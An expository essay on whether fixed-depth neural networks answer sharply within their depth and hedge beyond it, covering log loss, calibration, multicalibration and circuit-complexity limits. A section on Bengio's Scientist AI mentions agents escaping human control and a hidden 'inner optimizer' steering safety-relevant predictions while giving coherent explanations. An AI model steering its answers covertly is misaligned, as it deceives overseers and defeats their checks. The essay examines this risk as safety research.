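# Solving easy questions and hedging hard ones in fixed-depth neural networks

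## What does it mean for a network to solve some questions and hedge others?

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer transforms the numbers that encode a question, the second transforms the first layer's result, and so on until the last layer outputs a probability for each possible answer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Each layer uses the previous layer's result, so depth limits how many steps the network can compute in sequence before it answers. A wider network, with more numbers in each layer, can do more computation in parallel but has no additional sequential steps.

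The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists fixed depth among the basic limits of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The limit applies even to very deep networks. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image recogniser whose 152 layers run the same sequence of operations however long the problem is.

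Questions vary widely in how many steps they need. According to the hypothesis examined here, training makes a fixed-depth network answer confidently and correctly when it has enough layers for the question, and spread its probability over several answers when it does not. As networks grow, they solve more questions and hedge fewer. A more speculative part of the hypothesis is that the benefit of solving more questions pushes networks toward a kind of search inside the forward pass.

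### Sixty rotations

A regular dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical five-sided faces, can be rotated in 60 ways that leave it occupying the same space. Any of the twelve faces can end up on top, and for each of those the solid can sit in five positions. Doing one of these rotations after another always gives the same result as a single one of the 60. One of the 60 leaves the solid as it was, and each can be undone by one of the 60. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group, and they call combining its elements multiplication. The order of multiplication matters here, because tipping the solid and then spinning it generally leaves it in a different position from spinning it and then tipping it.

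The task is to read a list of n rotations and name the single rotation they amount to. A blind guess is right one time in 60. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this group of 60 rotations, known as A5, as its main test case. In one version, a language model reads a description of a series of rotations of an object and has to name the object's final orientation.

A person would probably multiply a list of n rotations one at a time, which takes n − 1 multiplications in sequence. A network can take fewer sequential steps because the grouping of the multiplications doesn't affect the result, as long as the rotations stay in order. One layer can multiply the first rotation by the second, the third by the fourth, and so on, all at once. The next layer multiplies the results in pairs. Eight rotations take three layers, and each additional layer doubles the length of list the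 network can handle. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes this as a parallel divide-and-conquer strategy.

If each layer merged rotations in pairs, two layers would cover 4 rotations, four layers 16 and eight layers 256. Answering in one pass, the transformers that He and colleagues trained correctly track about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The two smaller models presumably exceed the pairwise figures because a layer can merge more than two rotations at a time, and the eight-layer model presumably falls short because training does not find the best use of all its layers. Training supplied the correct running product at every position in the list, so poor feedback does not explain why the models lose track. He and colleagues conclude from circuit theory that no fixed depth beats guessing on long enough lists.

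A list's difficulty depends on how many steps remain after any shortcuts, not on its length alone. A wheel with 60 positions, six degrees apart, also has 60 rotations, but the order in which they are applied doesn't affect the result. A network can therefore add up the angles for the whole list at once and drop the full turns. On lists of 128 such rotations, the four-layer transformers of He and colleagues lose nothing by answering in a single pass.

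Language models can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model writes takes one more forward pass and becomes input to the next, so a model that writes down the running product after every rotation never has to multiply more than two at a time. Transformers trained to do this solved every length He and colleagues tried, up to 128. The hypothesis is about a single pass, so it applies to each step of a chain as much as to a model that answers at once. Some developers build models that answer at once. He and colleagues mention Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 and which returns probabilities over all possible answers from one pass.

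### Sharp answers, hedges and calibration

Suppose a four-layer network must multiply a list of rotations, and the product is one of 60 possible rotations. If the list has ten rotations, the network can finish the multiplication and give a sharp answer, which puts nearly all the probability on one rotation. If the list has a hundred, four layers are too few to finish. The network could still put 99% on one rotation, but it would be wrong about 59 times in 60. It could instead hedge, which means spreading probability over the answers it has not ruled out. Here it has ruled out none, so each rotation would get a probability of 1/60.

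A hedge need not be so flat. He and colleagues also tried a different group of 60 elements, in which simple counting narrows the product down to four candidates. On lists of 128 their one-pass networks were right one time in four, exactly what counting followed by a guess among the four would give. (A network of fixed depth could in principle finish this task. Training did not find the way.)

Whether a network hedges or commits to a guess depends on the penalty used to train it. The usual penalty is log loss (also called cross entropy), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1, about 4.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when it is 1/60, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The basic reason to expect hedging is that a confident wrong answer receives a larger penalty than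 an even spread of probability across the possible answers.

People who work on forecasting judge probabilities by their calibration. A network is calibrated if, of the answers it gives 70%, about 70% turn out right. Calibration describes a whole batch of answers and, as *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out, does not identify which 30% will be wrong. It is also easy to achieve. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) gives the example of a forecaster that always predicts the average, which is calibrated but not very useful, and says that good predictions should also be sharp. In the rotation task, a network that gave each possible answer a probability of 1/60, even for a list of one rotation, would be perfectly calibrated.

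A network can also be calibrated without distinguishing the questions it can solve from those it can't. Suppose half the lists are short enough to solve and the other half are far too long. A network that is right on all the short ones and guesses on the long ones will be right 50.8% of the time. If it gives its top answer a probability of 50.8% on every list, its probabilities match the frequencies. The hypothesis is that trained networks do better than this, with probabilities that follow the difficulty of the instance, meaning the particular question rather than the task in general. Log loss rewards this distinction. However, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several kinds of model and found that a lower log loss does not always go with better scores on its other measures, including calibration error.

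"Mixed strategy" is a natural name for this behaviour because the same network solves some instances, such as the list of ten, and hedges on others, such as the list of a hundred. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed, so it gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same list. The name can mislead because in game theory a mixed strategy is a random choice between moves, like that of a penalty taker who shoots left six times in ten.

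### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis breaks down as follows.

1. Networks answer sharply and correctly within their reach, and hedge beyond it.
2. The boundary between sharp answers and hedges moves outward as networks grow.
3. The gain from moving the boundary drives networks toward partial internal search: within a forward pass, they generate candidate answers or moves for the instance at hand, evaluate them and select among them.

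Accuracy alone cannot establish whether a network hedges. A network that is right one time in 60 may be assigning a probability of 1/60 to every rotation, or it may be assigning 99% to a single rotation that is nearly always wrong. He and colleagues report accuracy, so their results show where the networks stop solving questions but not what probabilities they assign to harder ones. The claim about hedging could also fail if networks spread probability over several answers to questions they had enough layers to solve.

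The rotation task offers some direct support for the claim about scale. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) measured the longest list of A5 elements that a model gets right more than 90% of the time. For transformers, that length kept rising as the number of layers went from one to eight. Signed Mamba, a model from another family, reached 35 elements with five layers but only 36 with eight. Extra layers make longer lists possible, but the model still has to learn to use those layers during training. A network can also scale in width or training data without gaining layers, and it is not obvious that the boundary should move in that case.

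The claim about search is by far the boldest, and the rotation example doesn't support it. Multiplying neighbours in pairs is a fixed procedure that doesn't propose or reject candidates, so a network that uses it to handle 110 rotations instead of 30 solves longer questions without searching. Narrowing down possibilities isn't enough to count as search either. An image classifier reduces a vast number of possible pictures to one label, layer by layer, without proposing and checking candidates. Search would help with other kinds of question, such as a chess position or a puzzle where checking a solution is easier than finding one. The claim is limited to "partial" search because a fixed number of layers limits how many rounds of proposing and checking the network can do.

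The hypothesis combines ideas from researchers who were studying other questions. He and colleagues ask when a transformer needs its chain of thought, which bears on how much it can compute in one pass, but they do not claim that log loss leads to search. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss the idea that uncertainty can stand for missing computation, but they do not claim that trained networks show a boundary of the kind described above. Connecting these lines of work is an inference, and each claim needs its own evidence.

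### The Scientist AI and computational uncertainty

That 2025 paper also illustrates why this matters outside the theory of neural networks. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, could escape human control. As an alternative, they propose the Scientist AI, which explains and predicts without acting. Its world model generates theories that might account for the data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. Its inference machine then answers questions, ideally by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. This average is the Bayesian probability of an answer, given the initial assumptions and the data.

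Exact averaging takes too much computation to be feasible. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. Estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else that could have wetted it, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially. Their solution is amortised inference, in which developers use a lot of computation to train a neural network once to approximate the answers. Each query then takes only a quick run of the network.

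The network can therefore be uncertain even when it has all the information. The same paper gives the example of the board game Go, where nine rules on a page of code fully define the game, but nobody can compute perfect play from them. Similarly, the multiplication table for the 60 rotations determines every answer in the rotation task, but a shallow network still cannot work out a long product.

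Section 3.5 of the paper, on finite compute, argues that more computing power and larger networks should bring the outputs ever closer to the correct probabilities. Those probabilities are the unique best solution to the training objective, and the world model can supply as many synthetic examples as the developers have the resources to use. This guarantee applies only in the limit, and the authors concede that no actual network can compute the most accurate answer to every query. They liken a network's immediate output to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, and say that further computation at run time can improve it. The results on rotations add that longer training will not enable a four-layer network to compute the product of an arbitrarily long list. The network must either be deeper or run more than once.

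Bengio and colleagues point out that training may find a good theory but get the details slightly wrong. Established methods can then put a confidence interval around the network's probabilities, and a cautious user can allow for its width. Researchers usually call uncertainty that comes from a lack of data "epistemic". Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "computational uncertainty" for what imperfect training leaves behind, because more computation would reduce it without any more data.

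Training may also miss a good theory. They compare the learner to a visually impaired person who searches for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter and cannot be sure that none remain. This is a problem for the claim about hedging, because a network that has never found a theory may well give it no weight, and its answer could then be confident and wrong.

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives LawZero's formal account of the design. The central component is a Predictor that takes a statement, with some context, and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the sample query that it will rain in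 Montreal on 1 January 2030, with a sample output of 0.05. The Predictor can compute this probability directly in a forward pass, or it can average over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes.

The rain example involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is about the weather itself, because today's data do not determine whether it will rain in 2030. The other is about the Bayesian probability of rain given those data. That probability is a definite number, so uncertainty about it can only come from too little computation. Bengio and colleagues make this point in the 2026 paper, and they measure computational uncertainty by the entropy of the Predictor's output on questions about such probabilities (how spread out the output is). The product of a hundred known rotations involves only computational uncertainty. The correct probability is 1 for one rotation and 0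 for the other 59, so any spread in the output reflects computation that the network has not done.

The designers expect all this of the system but have not shown it in a trained one. The 2026 paper assumes that the trained Predictor converges to the Bayesian probabilities, derives from this that confident errors become vanishingly rare, and leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components of the system. The expectation matters because a hedge would serve as a safety check. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described reading the Predictor's output as "true", "false" or "unknown" and holding back from an action when its harmlessness is unknown.

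### Searching for an answer and having a goal

Search inside the Predictor would interest these designers because they deliberately put that kind of work elsewhere. The Explainer proposes its hypotheses in ordinary language, and any planning belongs to separate program code that people can audit, whereas a search within the weights would be hidden. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related worry that remains, which is that an "inner optimizer" in the weights could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such steering would take many coordinated departures from the Bayesian probabilities, that training penalises these departures, and that nothing in training selects for them.

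The last part of that reply depends on a rule they call consequence-invariance, under which training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The rule does not exclude the search described in claim 3. If searching makes predictions more accurate, training for accuracy alone favours it, even without any signal about consequences.

That need not be a danger, since searching for the right answer differs from having a goal. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By their account, a classifier trained on log likelihood (equivalently, log loss) has no such preference, but it acquires one if its makers give one class double weight. A chess engine also has one, because it prefers winning to losing.

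A network can search without trying to bring about an outcome, though the two are easy to confuse because chess engines do both. Suppose a predictor has to say which move a particular grandmaster will play next. It might go through the candidate moves, estimate how likely the player is to choose each one, and report the probabilities, all without trying to make either player win. The trouble would begin if the network came to score its possible answers by what would happen once it gave them instead of by whether they were correct. A network that could already generate and compare candidates would have less left to learn before it could do that, though how much less is hard to say.

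## Why does training reward a hedge when the answer cannot be computed?

Training lowers a network's average log loss over a very large number of instances. The network has to output probabilities even for instances it has too few layers to solve, so training favors whichever probabilities minimize that average.

### The best probabilities for unfinished work

Let x be the instance and y its correct answer. Let f(x), the features of the instance, be whatever the network has computed about x before its last layer produces probabilities. For a list of ten rotations, f(x) might be the product of all ten. For a list of a hundred, it might be the length of the list and the products of a few short stretches. If two instances have the same features, the network gives them the same probabilities, because the last layer uses only the features.

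Suppose the correct answer is A for 70% of the instances that share one value of f(x), and B for the rest. If the network gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q, its average loss on this group is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 nats at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, the fraction of these instances for which A is correct.

The same holds for any number of answers. Write P(y | f(x)) for the fraction of instances with features f(x) whose correct answer is y. A network that outputs some other distribution q pays an extra loss, averaged over the group, of

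Σ P(y | f(x)) ln [ P(y | f(x)) / q(y) ],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because ln t is never greater than t − 1, the sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only when q equals P. The output with the lowest expected log loss is therefore P(y | f(x)). The loss that remains is the average of −ln P(y | f(x)) over all instances. Information theorists call it the conditional entropy of the answer given the features and write it H(Y | f(X)), with capitals because the instance is now a random one.

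This rule produces both sharp answers and hedges, without a separate instruction to hedge. When the features determine the answer, P(y | f(x)) is 1 for that answer and the loss is 0. When they narrow it down to m equally likely candidates, the best output gives each candidate probability 1/m and the loss is ln m, which is 1.39 nats for four candidates and 4.09 for sixty.

In the rotation task, the entropy of the answer given the whole instance, H(Y | X), is zero, so H(Y | f(X)) measures what Bengio and colleagues call computational uncertainty.

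The derivation only works if the features f(x) are information in a form that the last layer can use. The network receives the entire list as input, so it always has the information needed to determine the answer, but not always in such a form. An encrypted copy of the answer in the network's intermediate numbers, for example, would not count as a feature.

Multiplying only some of a list of random rotations doesn't help a network predict the final result. If it correctly multiplies 99 out of 100, the missing rotation could turn the result into any of the 60 possible rotations with equal probability, so the best output is still a probability of 1/60 for each. In other tasks, partial work can improve the prediction, which affects how sharp a boundary to expect between solving and hedging.

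### What each strategy costs

Suppose each instance has one of 60 equally likely answers. A network can solve 70% of the instances, and on the other 30% it computes nothing relevant to the answer. Here are four things it could do.

| Strategy | Average loss (nats) | Top answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sharply on the 70%, recognise the other 30% and spread evenly there | 1.23 | 70.5% |
| Put 0.705 on a candidate every time | 1.81 | 70.5% |
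| Put 0.99 on a candidate every time | 2.57 | 70.5% |
| Spread evenly over all 60 answers every time | 4.09 | 1.7% |

The first figure is 0.3 × ln 60, since the solved instances add no loss. The second applies to a network that cannot distinguish the two kinds of instance. It always produces a candidate, which is correct on the 70% of instances it solves and random on the rest, so the candidate is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3/60 = 0.705. The network minimizes its expected loss by assigning probability 0.705 to its candidate and dividing the remaining 0.295 equally among the other 59 answers, at 0.005 each.

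Putting a probability of 0.99 on the candidate lowers the loss slightly on the instances the network has solved but raises it far more on the others, where the correct answer now has a probability of about 0.00017. At 0.99999, the average loss would reach 4.60 nats, and a network that is right seven times in ten would score worse than one that ignores the question.

Recognising the hard instances lowers the loss from 1.81 to 1.23 nats, a reduction of 0.58. The reduction can be at most 0.61 nats, the entropy of the 70/30 split, because recognition only reveals which group an instance belongs to. This limit would be the same with a million possible answers instead of 60, but the loss on each unsolved instance grows with the number of answers.

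Now suppose that a few more layers let the network solve another 5% of instances. If it recognises the hard ones, its average loss falls by 0.05 × ln 60 = 0.20 nats. If it does not, the loss falls slightly more, by about 0.25 nats, because the network can also raise the probability it puts on every candidate, including the ones that were already right. Either way, training still rewards solving more instances, even when the network hedges on the rest.

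However, log loss also rewards partial solutions. Ruling out half of the 60 answers on every hard instance saves 0.3 × ln 2 = 0.21 nats, about as much as solving another 5% of instances. Ruling out all but four, as counting does for the other 60-element group that He and colleagues tested, would save 0.81 nats. So the penalty alone is no reason to expect a clean division between solved and unsolved questions. That division should appear in tasks like multiplying random rotations, where partial work rules out no answers. In tasks where partial work helps, the change should be more gradual, with the hedge covering fewer answers as the network improves.

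### Fixed answers that look random

It can be reasonable to put a probability of 1/60 on a fact that simple arithmetic settles, if you cannot do the arithmetic. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) illustrates this with a car's licence plate. The plate reads 7614829, and a friend offers a bet on whether the number is prime. Roughly 6% of numbers of that size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the figure to about 22%. Someone who cannot factor seven-digit numbers mentally has good reason to bet at those odds, even though the number is not prime (it equals 271 × 28099).

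Kosoy formalizes this by defining an optimal polynomial-time estimator as a polynomial-time algorithm whose average squared error no other polynomial-time algorithm can beat by more than a negligible amount. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Under some further conditions, such estimators are calibrated. For certain yes-or-no questions constructed from cryptographic functions, the optimal estimate is always 1/2, which is a complete hedge.

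*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of conditional entropy as the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in a fixed family can achieve. The minimum covers every way the family can compute features and turn them into probabilities, so we no longer need to assume that the features come from elsewhere. If the family contains all possible predictors, the definition gives the ordinary conditional entropy H(Y | X). Adding predictors to the family can never raise the value. Adding layers to a neural network therefore cannot raise the best achievable loss, provided that the deeper networks can still compute whatever the shallower ones could.

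Computation can therefore create usable information. An intercepted message and its decrypted text contain the same information in the ordinary sense, since a reader with unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But a reader with limited computation can predict far more from the decrypted text.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which a simple computation produces something that looks random. Of all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, the paper picks the one that minimizes the sum of its length in bits and its expected log loss on the data, also in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). That program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. Its length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure a computationally limited observer can find in the data.

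The clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program cryptographers use to stretch a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Anyone with the seed can reproduce every bit of the output, but without it, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage.

Suppose the seed has k bits and the output has n. The ordinary entropy of the output is only k bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy for a polynomial-time observer is greater than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the negligible advantage. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, the entropy would be 256 bits for an observer with unlimited computation and almost a million bits for a polynomial-time observer. A polynomial-time observer who predicts the output bit by bit cannot do noticeably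 better than giving each value 50%, for a loss of one bit per prediction. Putting 99% on a guess would give an average loss of 3.3 bits.

The epiplexity of this output stays close to a small constant, so there is almost nothing to learn from it. A network could train on such strings indefinitely without lowering its loss. One of the cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues tested behaves similarly. Hedging is therefore the best available policy.

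Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, so the theorem relies on the standard assumption in cryptography that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The theorem also limits the observer's time, while the limit here is on depth. A polynomial-time observer can multiply a hundred rotations in 99 easy steps, so the product does not look random to it, but a network with four layers is a much weaker observer. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have also studied generators for observers with limited circuit depth, and they suggest that the gap between fixed depth and the variable depth of a chain of thought may matter for machine learning.

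### Does the best network of a given size hedge in the right places?

The output described so far is the best one for given features, but a network of limited size might not produce it. Turning features into the right probabilities uses some of the network's nodes, and the network might lower its loss further by using them for something else. For example, logistic regression is a simple model that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve, and even the version with the lowest possible loss need not be calibrated.

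*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is limited for neural networks. Its theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed rotation is the product of a given list of rotations. Let p(x) be the network's probability of "yes" for question x, and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Let c be a second, smaller network with k nodes that takes the question and p(x) as input and outputs a number between −1 and 1. If c outputs 1 for long lists and 0 for all others, it picks out the long lists as a group.

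The average of c × (y − p(x)) over all instances then equals the group's share of the instances multiplied by the gap between the fraction of yes answers in the group and the network's average probability of yes in the group. If this average stays between −γ and γ, for some small γ, for every network with k nodes, the predictor is multicalibrated with error γ. Unlike ordinary calibration, multicalibration also tests the probabilities within every group that a small network can pick out.

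The theorem holds for any k and any positive number α. For all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, every n-node network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for that size is multicalibrated with error at most √(α + ε).

The proof works by correcting a violation. Suppose that for some small network c, the average of c × (y − p(x)) is β rather than zero. Adding β × c to the original network's probability, and clipping the result to stay between 0 and 1, lowers the squared loss by at least β². The corrected predictor is itself a neural network, with n nodes for the original, k for c and two for the clipping. So if the best network of size n had a large violation, a network with k + 2 more nodes could do substantially better.

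The parameter α is the largest improvement from k + 2 extra nodes that one is willing to overlook. At any size where the extra nodes would lower the best possible loss by no more than α, β² cannot exceed α + ε, which gives the error bound. The remaining sizes are the exceptions. The squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and the best loss never rises with size, so as the size increases in steps of k + 2 nodes, the best loss can fall by more than α at most 1/α times. The steps have k + 2 possible starting points, so there are at most (k + 2)/α exceptions.

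The repair would improve the earlier predictor, which gives its proposed product a 50.8% chance of being right on every list, short or long. For a small network that detects the short lists, which make up half the total, the violation is 0.5 × (1 − 0.508), or about 0.25. Adding 0.25 to the predictor's probability on short lists lowers the squared loss by about 0.09, more than the guaranteed 0.06. The best network of a given size will already include any correction this large, unless that size is one of the exceptions.

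Suppose k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001. The best network of each size then has an error of at most 0.01, except at roughly ten million sizes, which is 1% of the sizes up to a billion. An error of 0.01 allows a gap of two percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies for a group that makes up half of all instances, ten points for a group that makes up a tenth, and any gap at all for a group that makes up a hundredth. The guarantee therefore covers only groups that are large enough.

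The main theorem uses squared loss, but Błasiok and colleagues extend it to log loss in an appendix. With log loss, the number of exceptions is at most ln 2 × (k + 1)/α and the error is at most √((α + ε)/2). Both bounds are slightly tighter than those for squared loss.

The exceptional sizes are those at which a small addition to the network would lower the loss substantially, for example by letting the network answer a new batch of questions. The guarantee is therefore weakest for networks that are just short of such an improvement. Błasiok and colleagues also show that a small penalty on network size during training would avoid the exceptions, because a network would then stop growing only when extra nodes would reduce the loss by less than they add to the penalty.

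The theorem also counts nodes, not layers, and the repair may need extra depth. The paper notes that the results can be extended to networks with a given number of hidden layers but does not work this out. The extension looks easy when the small network takes only the question as input, because it can run alongside the main network. With log loss, its output is then added to a number the last layer already computes. A small network that needs the main network's answer as input requires more layers after the main network, and a network of fixed depth may not have them. Detecting that a list is long requires only the question, so the guarantee plausibly still holds in the case that matters most here.

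The most serious limitation is that all this applies only to the best network of a given size. Błasiok and colleagues assume unlimited data and computation for training, and they say their results do not apply to particular training methods such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights in many small steps. They also warn against taking the theorem as a guarantee that any trained network will be well calibrated.

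### What ordinary training can be expected to find

A weaker argument covers networks that are not the best of their size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers all the outputs to which a language model assigns more than some threshold probability. Suppose we multiply those probabilities by a factor s, then rescale all the model's probabilities so that they sum to 1. At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the size of the slope of the log loss equals the gap between the total probability the model gives these outputs and how often they occur. If the two differ, slightly increasing or decreasing s lowers the loss. A model miscalibrated in this way is therefore not even at a local minimum, provided that its weights can express the rescaling.

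*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proves a more general version. It considers adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the model's top answer according to how confident the model is, such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, reduce it to 60%". A model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level if and only if no such adjustment would lower its log loss. For confidence to match accuracy, training therefore only has to find these easy improvements, which is a much weaker requirement than finding the best possible network. It is plausible that training does find them, but this is an assumption.

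But this argument is weaker than the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues. The predictor that always outputs 50.8% has the right confidence on average, and no adjustment that depends on confidence alone can improve it. To do better, the network also has to compute something that distinguishes the two kinds of list.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their prediction in more than 650 experiments on models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text with log loss, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, including on grade-school and competition mathematics, where the question determines the answer. Smaller models got fewer questions right than larger ones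 but were no worse calibrated. We would expect this if weaker models are less confident when they cannot solve a question, but the results are averages over whole sets of questions, so we cannot tell from them whether the limit was computation or missing knowledge.

This kind of hedge may not show in what a model writes. If a model gives each of 60 answers a probability of 1/60 and then picks one at random to write down, the reader sees a single definite answer that is wrong 59 times in 60. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models produce many false statements this way, and that good calibration makes such errors unavoidable when the model lacks the facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The differences between the replies reflect the spread of probability across possible answers, which a reader could not detect from one reply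 alone.

### When the argument fails

Everything above depends on log loss or a similar penalty, where reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score. Much of the later training of language models instead uses reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, in which the model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose the features leave three candidate answers, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A model that picks answers in those proportions averages a reward of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, while one that always gives the first answer averages 0.4. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by always giving the most probable answer, however weak the evidence for it.

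When all 60 answers are equally likely, every policy earns 1/60 on average, whether it hedges evenly across the answers or confidently guesses one. The first three strategies in the table above have very different losses but the same accuracy, so a right-or-wrong reward scores them equally. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about tests that give no credit for "I don't know", where abstaining never improves the expected score.

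Experiments support this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained further on example answers, still with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer, and it was significantly miscalibrated. Later training of this sort usually made models overconfident.

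The problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and adds a Brier score to the reward, which penalises the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The paper proves that the combined reward favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new method improved it and kept accuracy high. Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler change for tests. The test would announce a threshold, such as 90%, and deduct nine points for a wrong answer, so that answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. This encourages a model to abstain but doesn't reward it for spreading probability correctly over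 the remaining candidates.

Even with log loss, a network may also fail to learn to hedge if it gets too little training on hard questions. Putting 0.99 on a random candidate raises the expected loss on a hard question by about 4.4 nats compared with an even spread over 60 answers. If only one instance in 10,000 is that hard, the average loss rises by just 0.0004 nats, and training may end long before it corrects so small an error. Training provides no correction for questions harder than any in the training data. P(y | f(x)) describes the instances that the network trained on, and if all of those were short enough to solve, being confident about long ones never raised the training loss.

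Repetition causes a different problem, because a network trained many times on the same few instances can memorise their answers, including the answers to questions it cannot work out. Training then rewards confidence on hard questions, and that confidence may carry over to new ones. Błasiok and colleagues point out that most large language models are trained on their data only once, so their training loss is a fair estimate of their loss on new instances.

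Finally, the argument applies less well to answers that follow a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common of 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but in many cases it was only modestly more frequent than the others. To correct this, a model would have to adjust its first words according to how likely it was to reach each final answer, which it cannot estimate on a hard problem until it has done the reasoning.

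## How far can a network of a given depth compute?

Many other questions allow the same kind of shortcut as multiplying rotations in pairs. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, gives some idea of where such shortcuts stop working.

### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose nine boxes, labelled A to I, each contain a note naming a box. The note in A names F, F names C, C names H, H names B, B names E, E names G, G names D and D names I. The note in I names I itself, so the trail ends there. Which box comes eight steps after A?

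A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for each item in its input. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information between items, so the numbers for box A can come to include the note from box F. A network that follows the trail one box at a time uses one layer per step, so it can take L steps with L layers.

It gets much further by updating the entries for all the boxes at once. Each entry starts as the box's own note, and each layer replaces it with the current entry of the box it names. These are the entries that matter for the trail from A:

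| Box | Note | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | C | B | I |
| C | H | B | G | I |
| B | E | G | I | I |
| G | D | I | I | I |

A's entry is initially F and F's is C, so the first layer changes A's entry to C, two steps along the trail. The same layer changes C's entry to B, two steps beyond C. The second layer joins these two stretches, changing A's entry to B, four steps along. By then B's entry is I, four steps beyond B, so the third layer changes A's entry to I, which is the answer.

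Programmers call this pointer doubling. Three layers reach 8 steps, ten layers reach 1,024, and L layers reach 2^L. The input doesn't show in advance which boxes lie on the trail from A, so the network has to update all nine entries in every layer. This takes 27 lookups in three rounds, instead of 8 lookups in eight rounds.

### What constant depth rules out

Pointer doubling fails on trails longer than 2^L, but a better method might handle trails of every length with the same number of layers. Complexity theorists study questions like this with Boolean circuits, which turn input bits into output bits through a network of simple gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it contains, and its depth is the most gates that any signal has to pass through on its way to the output.

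A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve with the same depth for every input length and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that everything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0. They assume logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each of the transformer's internal numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens that logarithm is about 20, so the assumption is not far from practice, where 16 or 32 bits are common. They also show that a simple procedure can write down the right circuit for each input length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for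 Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that any problem proved to be beyond such circuits is therefore beyond these transformers.

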